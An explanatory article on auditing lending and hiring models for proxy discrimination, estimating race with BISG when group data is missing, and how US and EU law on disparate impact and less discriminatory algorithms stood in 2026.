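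Another approach is to include group during training and then score everyone as if they belonged to the same group. In the example, home ownership keeps its own weight of 2 and doesn't absorb the group effect. Without the group column its weight is 4, and the difference of 2 is a direct estimate of γδ. The estimate is less reliable when many inputs overlap, and group itself may be standing in for something the lender didn't record, such as family wealth.

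Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, audits decisions one at a time. The method replaces a person's protected characteristics and close proxies with the advantaged group's values, scores the person again and flags the decision if it changes. Barach tested it on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful job application. The replaced inputs were sex, race and whether the person was over 40, so the experiment didn't involve finding hidden proxies.

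Before any correction, the impact ratio was 0.078 for sex and 0.386 for race. Correcting every flagged decision raised the ratios to 0.449 and 0.582, still far below four-fifths. Barach attributes the remaining gap to "proxy leakage" from education, working hours and other inputs he had classed as merit. But his model had sex and race as inputs during training, so the omitted-variable result suggests that education and hours were less likely to absorb their effects. Much of the gap may instead come from inputs that predict income even after accounting for sex and race, and that also differ by group.

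### Testing within each group

A variable that predicts only because it reveals the group should stop predicting among people in the same group. In the pure proxy case, homeowners and other applicants within group A have the same creditworthiness. In the mixed case, where homeownership is partly a proxy and partly predictive in its own right, their creditworthiness differs by two points within group A, compared with four when the auditor combines the groups.

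An auditor should therefore check how large the effect is within groups, as well as whether it exists. In the mixture, home ownership would pass a test that only checked whether the effect exists, because it predicts within each group, but half its weight still comes from group membership. The comparison also needs enough people from each group, because small samples can miss real differences.

The groups may be too broad. An address might predict repayment among Hispanic applicants because it separates recent immigrants from people born in the country. It would then pass the test for ethnicity even though it stands in for national origin. If the recorded outcome is unfair to some people within a group, a variable that identifies them will also appear to have a legitimate effect.

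### Attribution scores

Attribution methods divide a model's score for one person among its inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, does this for a linear model by multiplying each input's weight by the difference between the person's value and a reference value. In the model without the group column, home ownership contributes four points to a homeowner's score if the reference applicant does not own a home.

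The attribution correctly describes the model, but it doesn't show that two of the four points came from group membership. The group column gets no attribution because it isn't one of the model's inputs. To divide the four points, the auditor would need data on group and outcomes, as in the within-group test.

Attribution can also mislead when the group column is present. Barach first tried ranking decisions by the share of total attribution from protected characteristics. This share had an AUC of 0.265 for identifying decisions that changed when he replaced those characteristics, which is worse than chance. Someone with a large share can be too far below the cut-off for the decision to change, while a small contribution can change the decision for someone close to it.

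Ranking by the change in score gave an AUC of 0.963, which is less impressive than it sounds because Barach used the same replacement to define which decisions counted as changed. Ranking people only by how close they were to the cut-off gave 0.883. Ranking by the change in score did help with the clearest cases. Reviewing 1% of decisions found half of the people who would have advanced but for their protected characteristics, though finding 80% required reviewing 34%.

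His explanations of individual decisions are less precise. One rejected person's score rose by 38.1 points after the replacement, but the contributions listed for sex, age and race add up to only 21.5. The list comes from a linear approximation of the model, so it could give a candidate a poor account of how much each characteristic mattered.

### Defining a proxy in logic

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses formal logic to define a proxy. One variable is a proxy for another if, in some context, knowing the first lets you infer the second with certainty. The context can't include either variable or be enough on its own to infer the second.

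Sonna and Grastien give an example from German credit data with no single women who wanted a car loan. Among people in the data who wanted one, being single therefore implies being male. They look for a minimal set of facts that guarantees a decision. For one applicant, whom they call Yahya, the set included being single and wanting a car loan, along with his age, savings and the duration of his last credit. The set didn't include gender, but every real applicant it could describe was a man, so they treat this as a case of proxy discrimination.

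They also prove that whenever such a proxy exists, two rules can make identical decisions about every real person even though only one of them depends on gender. Checking whether a rule mentions gender is then pointless, because the lender could replace it with an equivalent rule that passes.

Because the definition requires certainty, it excludes variables that only partly reveal group membership. In the earlier example, home ownership alone would not count as a proxy, since 30% of homeowners belong to group B, even though half its weight came from group membership. One single woman with a car loan would be enough to invalidate the inference about Yahya. The definition also doesn't depend on why a variable is predictive. Being single and wanting a car might be related to repayment for reasons unrelated to gender, and the explanation would still count as discriminatory.

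### How much of the effect comes from reconstructing race

Fuster and colleagues tried to measure how much triangulation matters in practice. They used 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared two models that did not use race, a logistic regression, which is the traditional method, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

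In a summary of the study, the researchers report that about 65% of white and Asian borrowers looked less risky under machine learning than under the traditional model, compared with about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. They simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates from these predictions. In the simulation, switching to machine learning raised the share of Black borrowers who could get a loan from 77.7% to 79.3%, but widened the gap between the average interest rates of Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers from about 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points.

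To find out why, Fuster and colleagues added race to the traditional model. If the random forest had improved mainly by reconstructing race, adding race should have produced most of that improvement. They then let the effects of the other inputs vary by race, and finally switched to machine learning.

| Measure of accuracy | Gain from race | Gain from letting other effects vary by race | Gain from machine learning |
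|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6.3% | 2.0% | 91.7% |
| Precision | 9.1% | 22.4% | 68.5% |
| R² (share of variation explained) | 3.4% | 4.4% | 92.2% |

On two of the three measures, race accounted for less than a tenth of the improvement. The result for precision is less clear, because race and its interactions accounted for almost a third. But when the researchers switched to machine learning first and then added race, machine learning accounted for at least 90% of the improvement on every measure, after rounding.

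These percentages divide up the improvement in accuracy, not the increase in disparity. In the 2022 published version, the researchers also attribute the wider differences in interest rates mainly to machine learning's ability to find more complicated relationships between the recorded inputs and default. This explanation is closer to the second of the three cases than to the first.

The omitted-variable formula helps explain why reconstruction mattered so little. Adding race to the random forest raised its AUC only from 0.8634 to 0.8641, so race added little predictive power once the model had credit scores, income and loan details. When γ is small, γδ is small too, however well the other inputs predict race. A lender with poorer financial data, or with thousands of variables about people's behaviour, could get a different result.

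### Apple Card and Earnest

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

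The department's report of March 2021 found no unlawful discrimination. The bank had not used sex in its decisions, and men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. Spouses who shared their money could still have very different credit records, for example if only one held the couple's loans. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

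The finding answers the complaint that the bank treated comparable men and women differently. It doesn't settle whether men's and women's credit records should differ in the first place. If a couple's accounts are usually in the husband's name, the wife may have a thinner credit record for reasons that have little to do with whether she would repay.

A Massachusetts case concerned a variable based on other people's behaviour. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. Some of the claims concerned its use of the cohort default rate, the share of a school's recent borrowers who default on federal student loans. The attorney general alleged that using this rate in refinancing decisions had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the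 allegation.

A school's default rate probably reflects both how well the school prepares students for work and the wealth and race of its students. Applicants for refinancing often have earnings and a payment history of their own, which a lender can examine directly. An auditor could therefore test whether the school's rate still predicts repayment among people of the same race with similar incomes, debts and payment records. If the rate is a much weaker predictor within such groups, the lender has a weak reason to judge applicants by what earlier students did.

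### Whether proxy discrimination requires intent

Redlining is the best-known form of proxy discrimination. When it is deliberate, a lender uses an applicant's neighbourhood because it indicates race. A model can learn the same connection without anyone planning it.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group and is useful to the organisation at least partly for that reason. They argue that it doesn't require intent, and they expect AI models to do it whenever a protected characteristic helps predict the outcome and the model lacks more direct information. In the home ownership example, the pure proxy and the mixture would both count, because γδ makes the variable more useful to the lender. A variable whose predictive power doesn't come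 from its link to the protected characteristic would not count, although it could still cause a disparate impact.

The National Council of Insurance Legislators, an organisation of US state lawmakers, adopted a narrower definition in 2021. It counts a neutral factor as a proxy only when someone intentionally substitutes it for a protected characteristic in order to discriminate. This protects an insurer that didn't know what its model had learned. It also avoids a practical problem with the broader definition. Because γδ is rarely exactly zero, a large share of the variables in an ordinary credit model could count as proxies unless some threshold is set.

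A definition of proxy discrimination based on intent would miss most of the proxies a model learns by itself. An applicant who loses four points for not owning a home loses them whether or not anyone planned it, and a company could avoid responsibility by never checking. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, finds that researchers variously define the term by statistical association, causal effect or intention, so people who condemn proxy discrimination may mean different things by it.

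The predictive definition is more useful for testing, because an auditor with data on groups and outcomes can estimate γδ but can't read a lender's intentions from a model. Intent matters more for assigning blame, or when the law doesn't cover disparate impact. It has become more important in US credit since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from its rules in April 2026. An audit can also affect the question of intent, because a lender that keeps using a model unchanged after learning that half the weight of home ownership comes from group membership can no longer say it didn't know.

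## Measuring disparity when group membership is not recorded

A home address can act as a proxy for race in a lending model because the two are correlated. Auditors deliberately use the same correlation to compare groups when they have no record of who belongs to which.

### Why the data are missing

US lenders often lack race data because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (CFPB, *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, 2014). Mortgages are the main exception. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, lenders must avoid racial discrimination without knowing their applicants' race.

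*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that lenders may ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, for compliance checks only. But many people don't answer such questions, including most of Pymetrics' applicants. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used data from a large Massachusetts health plan that had self-reported race for only 19% of its members, so the researchers had to estimate it for the rest.

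### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, Bayes' rule gives the probability of belonging to race r:

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r, s) / Pr(g | s)

The denominator is the same for every race, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 100%. BISG also assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. Pr(g | r, s) then equals Pr(g | r), and the formula becomes:

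Pr(r | s, g) ∝ Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, and the second is the share of all people of race r who live in that area.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's area is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and three in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying each group's surname share by its residents per 10,000 gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third.

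Using the area's racial mix is an easy mistake to make. If white people outnumber Black people five to one nationally, this area has 15 white residents for every Black one. Multiplying by that mix would give a probability of only 9%, because it counts the national ratio a second time when the surname figures already reflect it.

The CFPB took its surname figures from a census list of 151,671 names, which covers about 90% of the population, and excluded applicants whose names were not on it. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) predicts race for unlisted surnames from patterns in the listed ones. BIFSG, a common extension of BISG, adds first names.

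### Accuracy by group

BISG labels about 85% of Florida voters correctly, according to *STRATA* (2025), but its accuracy can differ greatly between groups. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared the most likely race under BIFSG with the self-reported race of more than 38 million registered voters in six southern states.

| Self-reported race | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
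|---|---|---|
| White | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Hispanic | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Black | 76.0% | 77.8% |
| Asian | 64.8% | 55.2% |

Some published accuracy figures give the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it, rather than the share of the group's members who are labelled correctly. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters in North Carolina, meaning that 73.9% of the people labelled Black are Black. The paper's counts also show that the method labelled only 65% of Black voters correctly and labelled 32% of them as white.

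Part of the gap between men and women comes from marriage. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, her surname indicates his race, which breaks the independence assumption. In North Carolina, Dasanaike looked up the earlier surnames of women who had changed theirs and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. BIFSG correctly labelled 10.9% of the Hispanic women using their current surnames and 50.6% using their earlier ones. For the Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%.

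These errors distort a comparison if the affected women's outcomes differ from those of other women in their group. Suppose 13% of Asian women have such a surname, and their loan approval rate is 10 percentage points higher than that of other Asian women. If BIFSG gives them an average 15% probability of being Asian, and gives the others 60%, it underweights them, and the estimated approval rate for Asian women is about one percentage point too low.

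Dasanaike found that omitting the married surname removed much of the bias from group estimates, although it can make individual women's labels less accurate. An auditor who chooses a method only by how many people it labels correctly might therefore choose the wrong one.

### Two ways to use the probabilities

An auditor can assign each applicant to their most likely group, or count each applicant partly in every group. An applicant with a 70% probability of belonging to group A would count as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

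Suppose the hypothetical lender's applicants live in two districts, and the auditor knows each district's group shares but not any applicant's group.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 680 of 800 (85%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |
| District 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |

The first method labels everyone in District 1 as group A and everyone in District 2 as group B. Under the second, group A's approval rate is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 48%, or 75.2%, and group B's is 54.8%.

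| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual groups | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Likeliest group | 82% | 48% | 34 points |
| Weighting by probability | 75.2% | 54.8% | 20.4 points |

Assigning applicants to their most likely group overstates the gap here because it counts a difference between richer and poorer districts as a difference between groups. Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understates the gap because it treats applicants in the same district as equally likely to get a loan, when group A applicants do better than group B applicants in both districts.

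Chen and colleagues derived the error from weighting. If G is a person's actual group, D is the decision, and Z is the information used to estimate the group, the error in group A's rate is:

−E[Cov(1{G = A}, D | Z)] / Pr(G = A)

Here 1{G = A} is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures how strongly membership and approval vary together among people with the same Z. In both districts it is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.024. Dividing by 0.5, group A's share of applicants, gives 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points, which is the difference between 80% and 75.2%.

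Weighting is therefore accurate if group and decision are unrelated among people with the same Z. Chen and colleagues point out that this condition holds automatically when a model makes the decision and Z includes all the model's inputs. To rely on this, the auditor would need a second data set that records those inputs and people's groups, but the census, for example, has no credit histories.

Chen and colleagues found the same opposite errors in about 17 million real mortgage applications that included self-reported race, when they estimated race from location alone. Assigning applicants to groups overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their group probabilities understated them. Raising the probability cut-off for assigning a group made the overstatement worse, and a 90% cut-off left 63% of applicants without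 a label.

Assigning each person to their most likely group can understate a disparity as well as overstate it. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that this method shrinks the measured gap within any one area if outcomes are unrelated to names among people of the same race in that area. This is compatible with the mortgage results, where the overstatement came mainly from differences between areas.

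Xin and colleagues found that using people's most likely race instead of their self-reported race overstated one gap and understated another in the same data set. They gave each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. The monthly gap between Black and white voters was $2.66 with self-reported race and $3.42 with most likely race. For Hispanic voters, the gap was $3.55 with self-reported race and $3.32 with most likely race. Because everyone of the same age and sex in a postcode got the same premium, the study could not show what happens when insurers treat neighbours differently.

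### What the data can rule out

An auditor can calculate every gap between groups that fits the data, instead of a single estimate. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two data sets. One links surnames and areas to decisions, and the other links surnames and areas to race. Neither shows which members of each race got the favourable decision.

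If a share q of a district's applicants belong to group A and a share d get loans, the share who do both must lie between these limits:

max(0, q + d − 1) ≤ Pr(group A and approved) ≤ min(q, d)

In District 1, q is 80% and d is 82%, so between 620 and 800 of the approved applicants belong to group A. In District 2, between 0 and 200 do. Group A's overall approval rate could therefore be from 62% to 100%. Group B received the rest of the 1,300 loans, so its rate falls from 68% to 30% as group A's rises. The gap could be from 6 percentage points in favour of group B to 70 in favour of group A.

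Better information about group membership would narrow this range, but more applicants would not. Suppose surnames let the auditor divide the applicants into two new sets of 1,000, one 95% group A with 800 approvals, and the other 95% group B with 500. The gap would have to be between 20 and 40 points, so the auditor could be sure that group A had the higher approval rate. Information that predicts the decision also helps, because if everyone with the same recorded data gets the same decision, only one gap is possible.

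Kallus and colleagues calculated the limits for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to estimate race. The ranges contained the true gaps but were wide, and all of them included zero. Adding income to county barely helped. The mortgage data had no surnames, so this wasn't a test of BISG. They also studied a formula for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, using genetic data that predicted both race and the right dose well. With these data, the limits showed that among patients who needed a high dose, the formula was less likely to identify Asian patients than others.

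The auditor can also narrow the range by making assumptions. One popular correction, BIRDiE, produces a single estimate by assuming that the outcome is unrelated to surname among people of the same race in the same area. Surnames changed at marriage can break this assumption too. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the gap in party support between Asian men and women.

### The Ally case

The best-known dispute over inferred race involves the car lender Ally. Dealers could raise the interest rate on an Ally loan, and Ally shared some of the extra revenue with them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department determined that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher rates because of this system. Good Jobs First lists $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties. Ally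 agreed to the consent order without admitting or denying wrongdoing (CFPB, *Stipulation and Consent to the Issuance of a Consent Order*, 2013).

The CFPB had used BISG because Ally's borrowers had not reported their race. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee objected that the case relied on flawed statistics rather than evidence of deliberate discrimination. The American Financial Services Association, an industry group, commissioned a study that tested BISG on mortgage applicants whose race was known. According to the car dealers' association NADA, the study found that the CFPB's method overestimated the number of Black borrowers by 41%. NADA also complained that the CFPB had ignored legitimate reasons for different prices, such as a dealer's discount to match a competing offer.

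CFPB officials acknowledged in internal documents that the proxy method might overestimate disparities, according to F&I Magazine's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015).

The error in the price gap depends on what the misclassified borrowers paid, so counting too many Black borrowers doesn't by itself mean that the CFPB overstated the gap. If white borrowers wrongly counted as Black paid typical white prices, they would have made the gap look smaller. The mortgage study could not show what Ally's misclassified customers paid. The complaint about matching offers is separate, since it would apply even if the CFPB had known everyone's race.

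Compensation raised a further problem because it had to be paid to individuals. Some of the cheques went to white borrowers, according to Auto Dealer Today's *House Republicans Ask Attorney General to Halt Ally Settlement Payouts* (2016). BISG can help estimate a gap between groups, but *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* notes that its developers did not design it to assign a race to individuals.

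### Asking, linking records and encryption

Asking people for their group membership avoids having to guess it for those who answer. But if those who answer differ from those who don't, the measured gap may be wrong for applicants as a whole. Kallus and colleagues note that patients may withhold their race because they fear discrimination, and an auditor may most need data on the patients who fear it most.

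A lender can link its data to official records instead of relying on people to report their group membership. This requires legal access and a reliable way to match people, and different records may list different groups for the same person. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* compared race in health records with race in Census Bureau data. Using the Census Bureau data raised the measured rate of type 2 diabetes among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders by 3.3 percentage points.

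A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, could hold the group data so that the lender never sees it. The lender would send its decisions and get back only totals for each group. The third party would have to protect the data from theft and withhold totals for very small groups, because those totals could reveal individuals' answers.

Encrypted computation can remove the need for one organisation to hold all the data. In a simple version, each applicant has a secret number, which is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Each applicant splits the number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one to the lender and the other to a regulator. Someone in group B might send 37 and −36. The lender and the regulator each add up their parts for the approved applicants, and their two totals add up to the number of approved applicants from group B. Neither learns any one person's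 group unless they pool their data. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single part reveals nothing.

Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that secure methods for such audits were lacking. Even a perfect method would need applicants to report their group truthfully, though some might be more willing to do so if the lender couldn't see the answer.

### What the EU AI Act allows

European data protection law lists racial or ethnic origin and health among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Age and sex are not on that list, so an auditor can usually compare men with women more easily than one ethnic group with another.

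In 2026 the EU widened the grounds for bias testing by adding Article 4a to the AI Act. It lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data in exceptional cases, when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the provider must show that alternatives such as synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The provider must also limit reuse, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a also extends the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk.

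The strict test was disputed. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the later political agreement restored that standard. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, although many of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

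Article 4a permits a bank to use data on ethnicity for an audit. But firms that don't record ethnicity, like most of those in the ACPR's workshops, would still have to ask their customers for it, obtain it elsewhere or estimate it.

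## From a measured disparity to a finding of discrimination

A 30-point gap in approval rates doesn't prove that the hypothetical lender broke the law. In a US disparate impact case, the court also asks why the lender uses its model and whether another model would have served the same purpose with a smaller gap.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer or lender can then defend the practice by showing that the business needs it. If the defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

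These steps grew out of *Griggs* and later employment cases, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. The CFPB's former commentary on Regulation B, which NCLC reproduces, applied them to credit. The commentary allowed a practice with a disparate impact only if the practice met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means.

The first step can fail even if the gap is large. The lender's gap might come from its model, from a minimum income rule that applies before the model, or from loan officers who override the score. Title VII plaintiffs must normally identify which practice is responsible, unless the parts of the process can't be analyzed separately. In housing cases, the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision requires "robust causality" between the defendant's policy and the gap.

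In the second step, an employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employers usually rely on a validation study, which compares applicants' scores with their later performance. Duke Power had no such study. A lender could show that borrowers with lower scores default more often. But this evidence is weaker when the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what the score is used to predict. The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed a validation against costs, although hospitals were using it to find the sickest patients.

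Age cases are easier to defend. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer rely on a "reasonable factor other than age". The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer using this defence doesn't have to show that it lacked a better alternative.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In older cases, the alternative might have been a different exam. With a predictive model, a developer can produce hundreds of alternatives from the same data. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory ones before putting a model into use. Their argument starts from model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be about equally accurate while making different decisions about individuals.

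Two models can make the same number of mistakes but have different impact ratios. The hypothetical lender's model makes 360 mistakes among 2,000 applicants. It approves 130 people who default, and it rejects 80 people in group A and 150 in group B who would have repaid. Another model might wrongly reject 130 people in group A and 100 in group B. It would also make 360 mistakes and approve the same number of people overall, but its impact ratio would be 0.73 instead of 0.63.

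To find such a model, the developer can train many versions with different inputs, settings or samples of past borrowers. Another method adds the disparity to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups' average scores)

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. As the developer raises λ, training puts more weight on closing the gap. The calculation needs each past borrower's group, but the finished model can score new applicants without it.

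The developer then plots each model's performance against its disparity. Suppose the lender earns $1,400 on each repaid loan and loses $2,600 on each default, and every model in the table approves 1,300 people.

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 800 | 500 | 0.63 | 130 | $1,300,000 |
| Model 1 | 830 | 470 | 0.57 | 128 | $1,308,000 |
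| Model 2 | 750 | 550 | 0.73 | 130 | $1,300,000 |
| Model 3 | 720 | 580 | 0.81 | 136 | $1,276,000 |
| Model 4 | 690 | 610 | 0.88 | 165 | $1,160,000 |
| Model 5 | 760 | 540 | 0.71 | 145 | $1,240,000 |

The lender can discard Model 5, because Models 2 and 3 both earn more with a smaller disparity. The current model is also hard to justify, since Model 2 earns the same profit with a smaller disparity. Models 1 to 4 form the frontier, where the lender can reduce the disparity further only by giving up some profit. The law clearly favours Model 2 over the current model, but it is less clear whether the lender must accept the 1.8% loss that comes with Model 3.

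Training many versions of a model can reveal a less discriminatory alternative, but it can't show that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can do both for linear models. It uses mixed-integer programming, an optimisation technique that can prove a solution is the best possible, to look for the model with the smallest disparity among those that perform at least as well as the lender's. If that model doesn't reduce the disparity, the lender has proof that no linear model using the same inputs could have done so on those data without performing worse. A different type of model, or a new input such as rent payments, might still do better.

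### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The online lender Upstart had this dispute with its own monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart would charge a hypothetical Howard University graduate more than a similar New York University graduate. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax examine its lending model. The firm published four reports, the last in March 2024.

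The monitor found that Upstart's model had lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap. It suggested calculating the statistical uncertainty around the current model's performance and treating an alternative as comparable if its performance fell within that range. Upstart disagreed, and the monitorship ended before they resolved the issue. Because the arrangement was voluntary, no court decided who was right.

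In the example, 130 of 1,300 loans defaulted, a rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval of about 8.4% to 11.6%. Model 3's rate of 10.5% is inside this interval and Model 4's 12.7% is outside it, so the monitor's approach would favour Model 3.

But the range depends on how much data the lender has. With 130,000 loans, it would shrink to about 9.8% to 10.2%, and Model 3 would no longer qualify, even though its cost per loan would be the same. A small lender could have to accept a loss that a large one could refuse. Lenders can use statistical uncertainty to judge whether a loss is real, but someone still has to decide how large a loss is acceptable. Upstart's side has the stronger argument about the method, but it doesn't follow that a lender should be able to reject an alternative because of any loss, however small.

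### Gains that vanish on new data

If a developer compares enough models, chance alone will make one look fairer than it is. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender's impact ratio of 0.625 has a standard error of about 0.022. If 100 models all had this true ratio and their sampling errors were independent, the best of them would appear to have a ratio of about 0.68. In practice, the developer would test the models on the same applicants, so their errors would be correlated and the best ratio would usually be overstated by less.

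A developer should choose a model using one set of applicants and measure its disparity on another set that was not used to choose it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model works without such separate data, because someone who already knows the outcomes could design a model that fits those people perfectly and fails on everyone else. They conclude that courts also need to ask whether the company's search for a less discriminatory model was reasonable.

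A gain can also disappear because the applicants change, as may have happened with Pymetrics' models. A model that reduces one disparity may also increase another. Model 2, for example, narrows the gap between groups A and B but might reject more women in both groups. The company should decide which groups and measures to check before it sees the results, so that it can't choose the comparison that most favors its preferred model.

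### Whether the search is itself disparate treatment

Replacing the current model with Model 2 would reduce approvals in group A by 50. A rejected applicant from group A could argue that the lender chose Model 2 because of its effect on his group, and that this is disparate treatment.

Critics of these searches point to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe it would have lost a disparate impact case.

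Defenders reply that New Haven took promotions away from identifiable people who had already passed. The Court said an employer may still consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. A lender that compares models before using any of them is closer to that situation. The chosen model also applies the same rule to everyone without using their group as an input, and no applicant has a right to the first model the developer happened to train.

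The last reply is the weakest because disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision, even if a lender that picked Model 2 by chance would make the same decisions as one that picked it to help group B. The lender is in a stronger position if it can give a reason unrelated to group, for example that Model 2 drops an input that adds almost nothing to accuracy. Courts have not settled how *Ricci* applies to choosing among models.

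Requiring the search by law raises a separate constitutional question. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the Office of Legal Counsel said in a June 2026 opinion that the federal government may not coerce employers into making decisions "motivated by race". If courts agree, they could strike down that requirement while still allowing companies to search voluntarily.

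### The argument over disparate impact

This constitutional objection is central to the Trump administration's case against disparate impact as a whole. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (April 2025), says the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" from differences in outcomes. It argues that companies respond by balancing their decisions by race, and that this stops them from choosing people on merit.

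The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adds that nearly every rule affects some groups more than others. Its policy statement quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who has offered $10,000 to charity if anyone can show her a job qualification that made a difference in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and who says she hasn't yet had to pay. The FTC also argues that gaps often have causes outside the organisation that measures them, and that courts can already uncover hidden intent in disparate treatment cases.

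Heriot is probably right that almost every qualification has some disparate impact. With enough applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. This supports requiring a gap of meaningful size, but it doesn't explain why a large gap should need no justification. The executive order's description of the presumption leaves out the second step, in which the company can defend its practice. The FTC answers that the defence is too uncertain to protect anyone, so companies avoid the risk by adjusting their numbers. But its statement relies mainly on judicial opinions and law review articles, which don't measure how often companies do this.

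Supporters of disparate-impact liability argue that intent is hard to prove and that a rule can exclude people needlessly even if nobody meant it to. Duke Power's diploma requirement is the classic example, because employees without diplomas were already doing the jobs well. A predictive model can learn a proxy without anyone intending it, so a law limited to intent would give a lender little reason to look for Model 2.

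The FTC also calls inferring race from surnames and addresses "dodgy" and lists the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test among other suspect statistical methods. Inferring race does produce errors. Fisher's exact test, however, only calculates how often chance would produce a gap, and a court that treats the result as proof of discrimination is misusing it.

### US law as of December 2026

The executive order directs federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to review pending cases and existing court orders. Neither the executive order nor the EEOC's planned rescission of the Uniform Guidelines can repeal Title VII, so private plaintiffs can still sue under the three steps.

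Credit law has changed more. Under the CFPB's rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate impact. The agency adopted the rule despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The new commentary still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A lender whose model learned a proxy by itself would generally not be covered.

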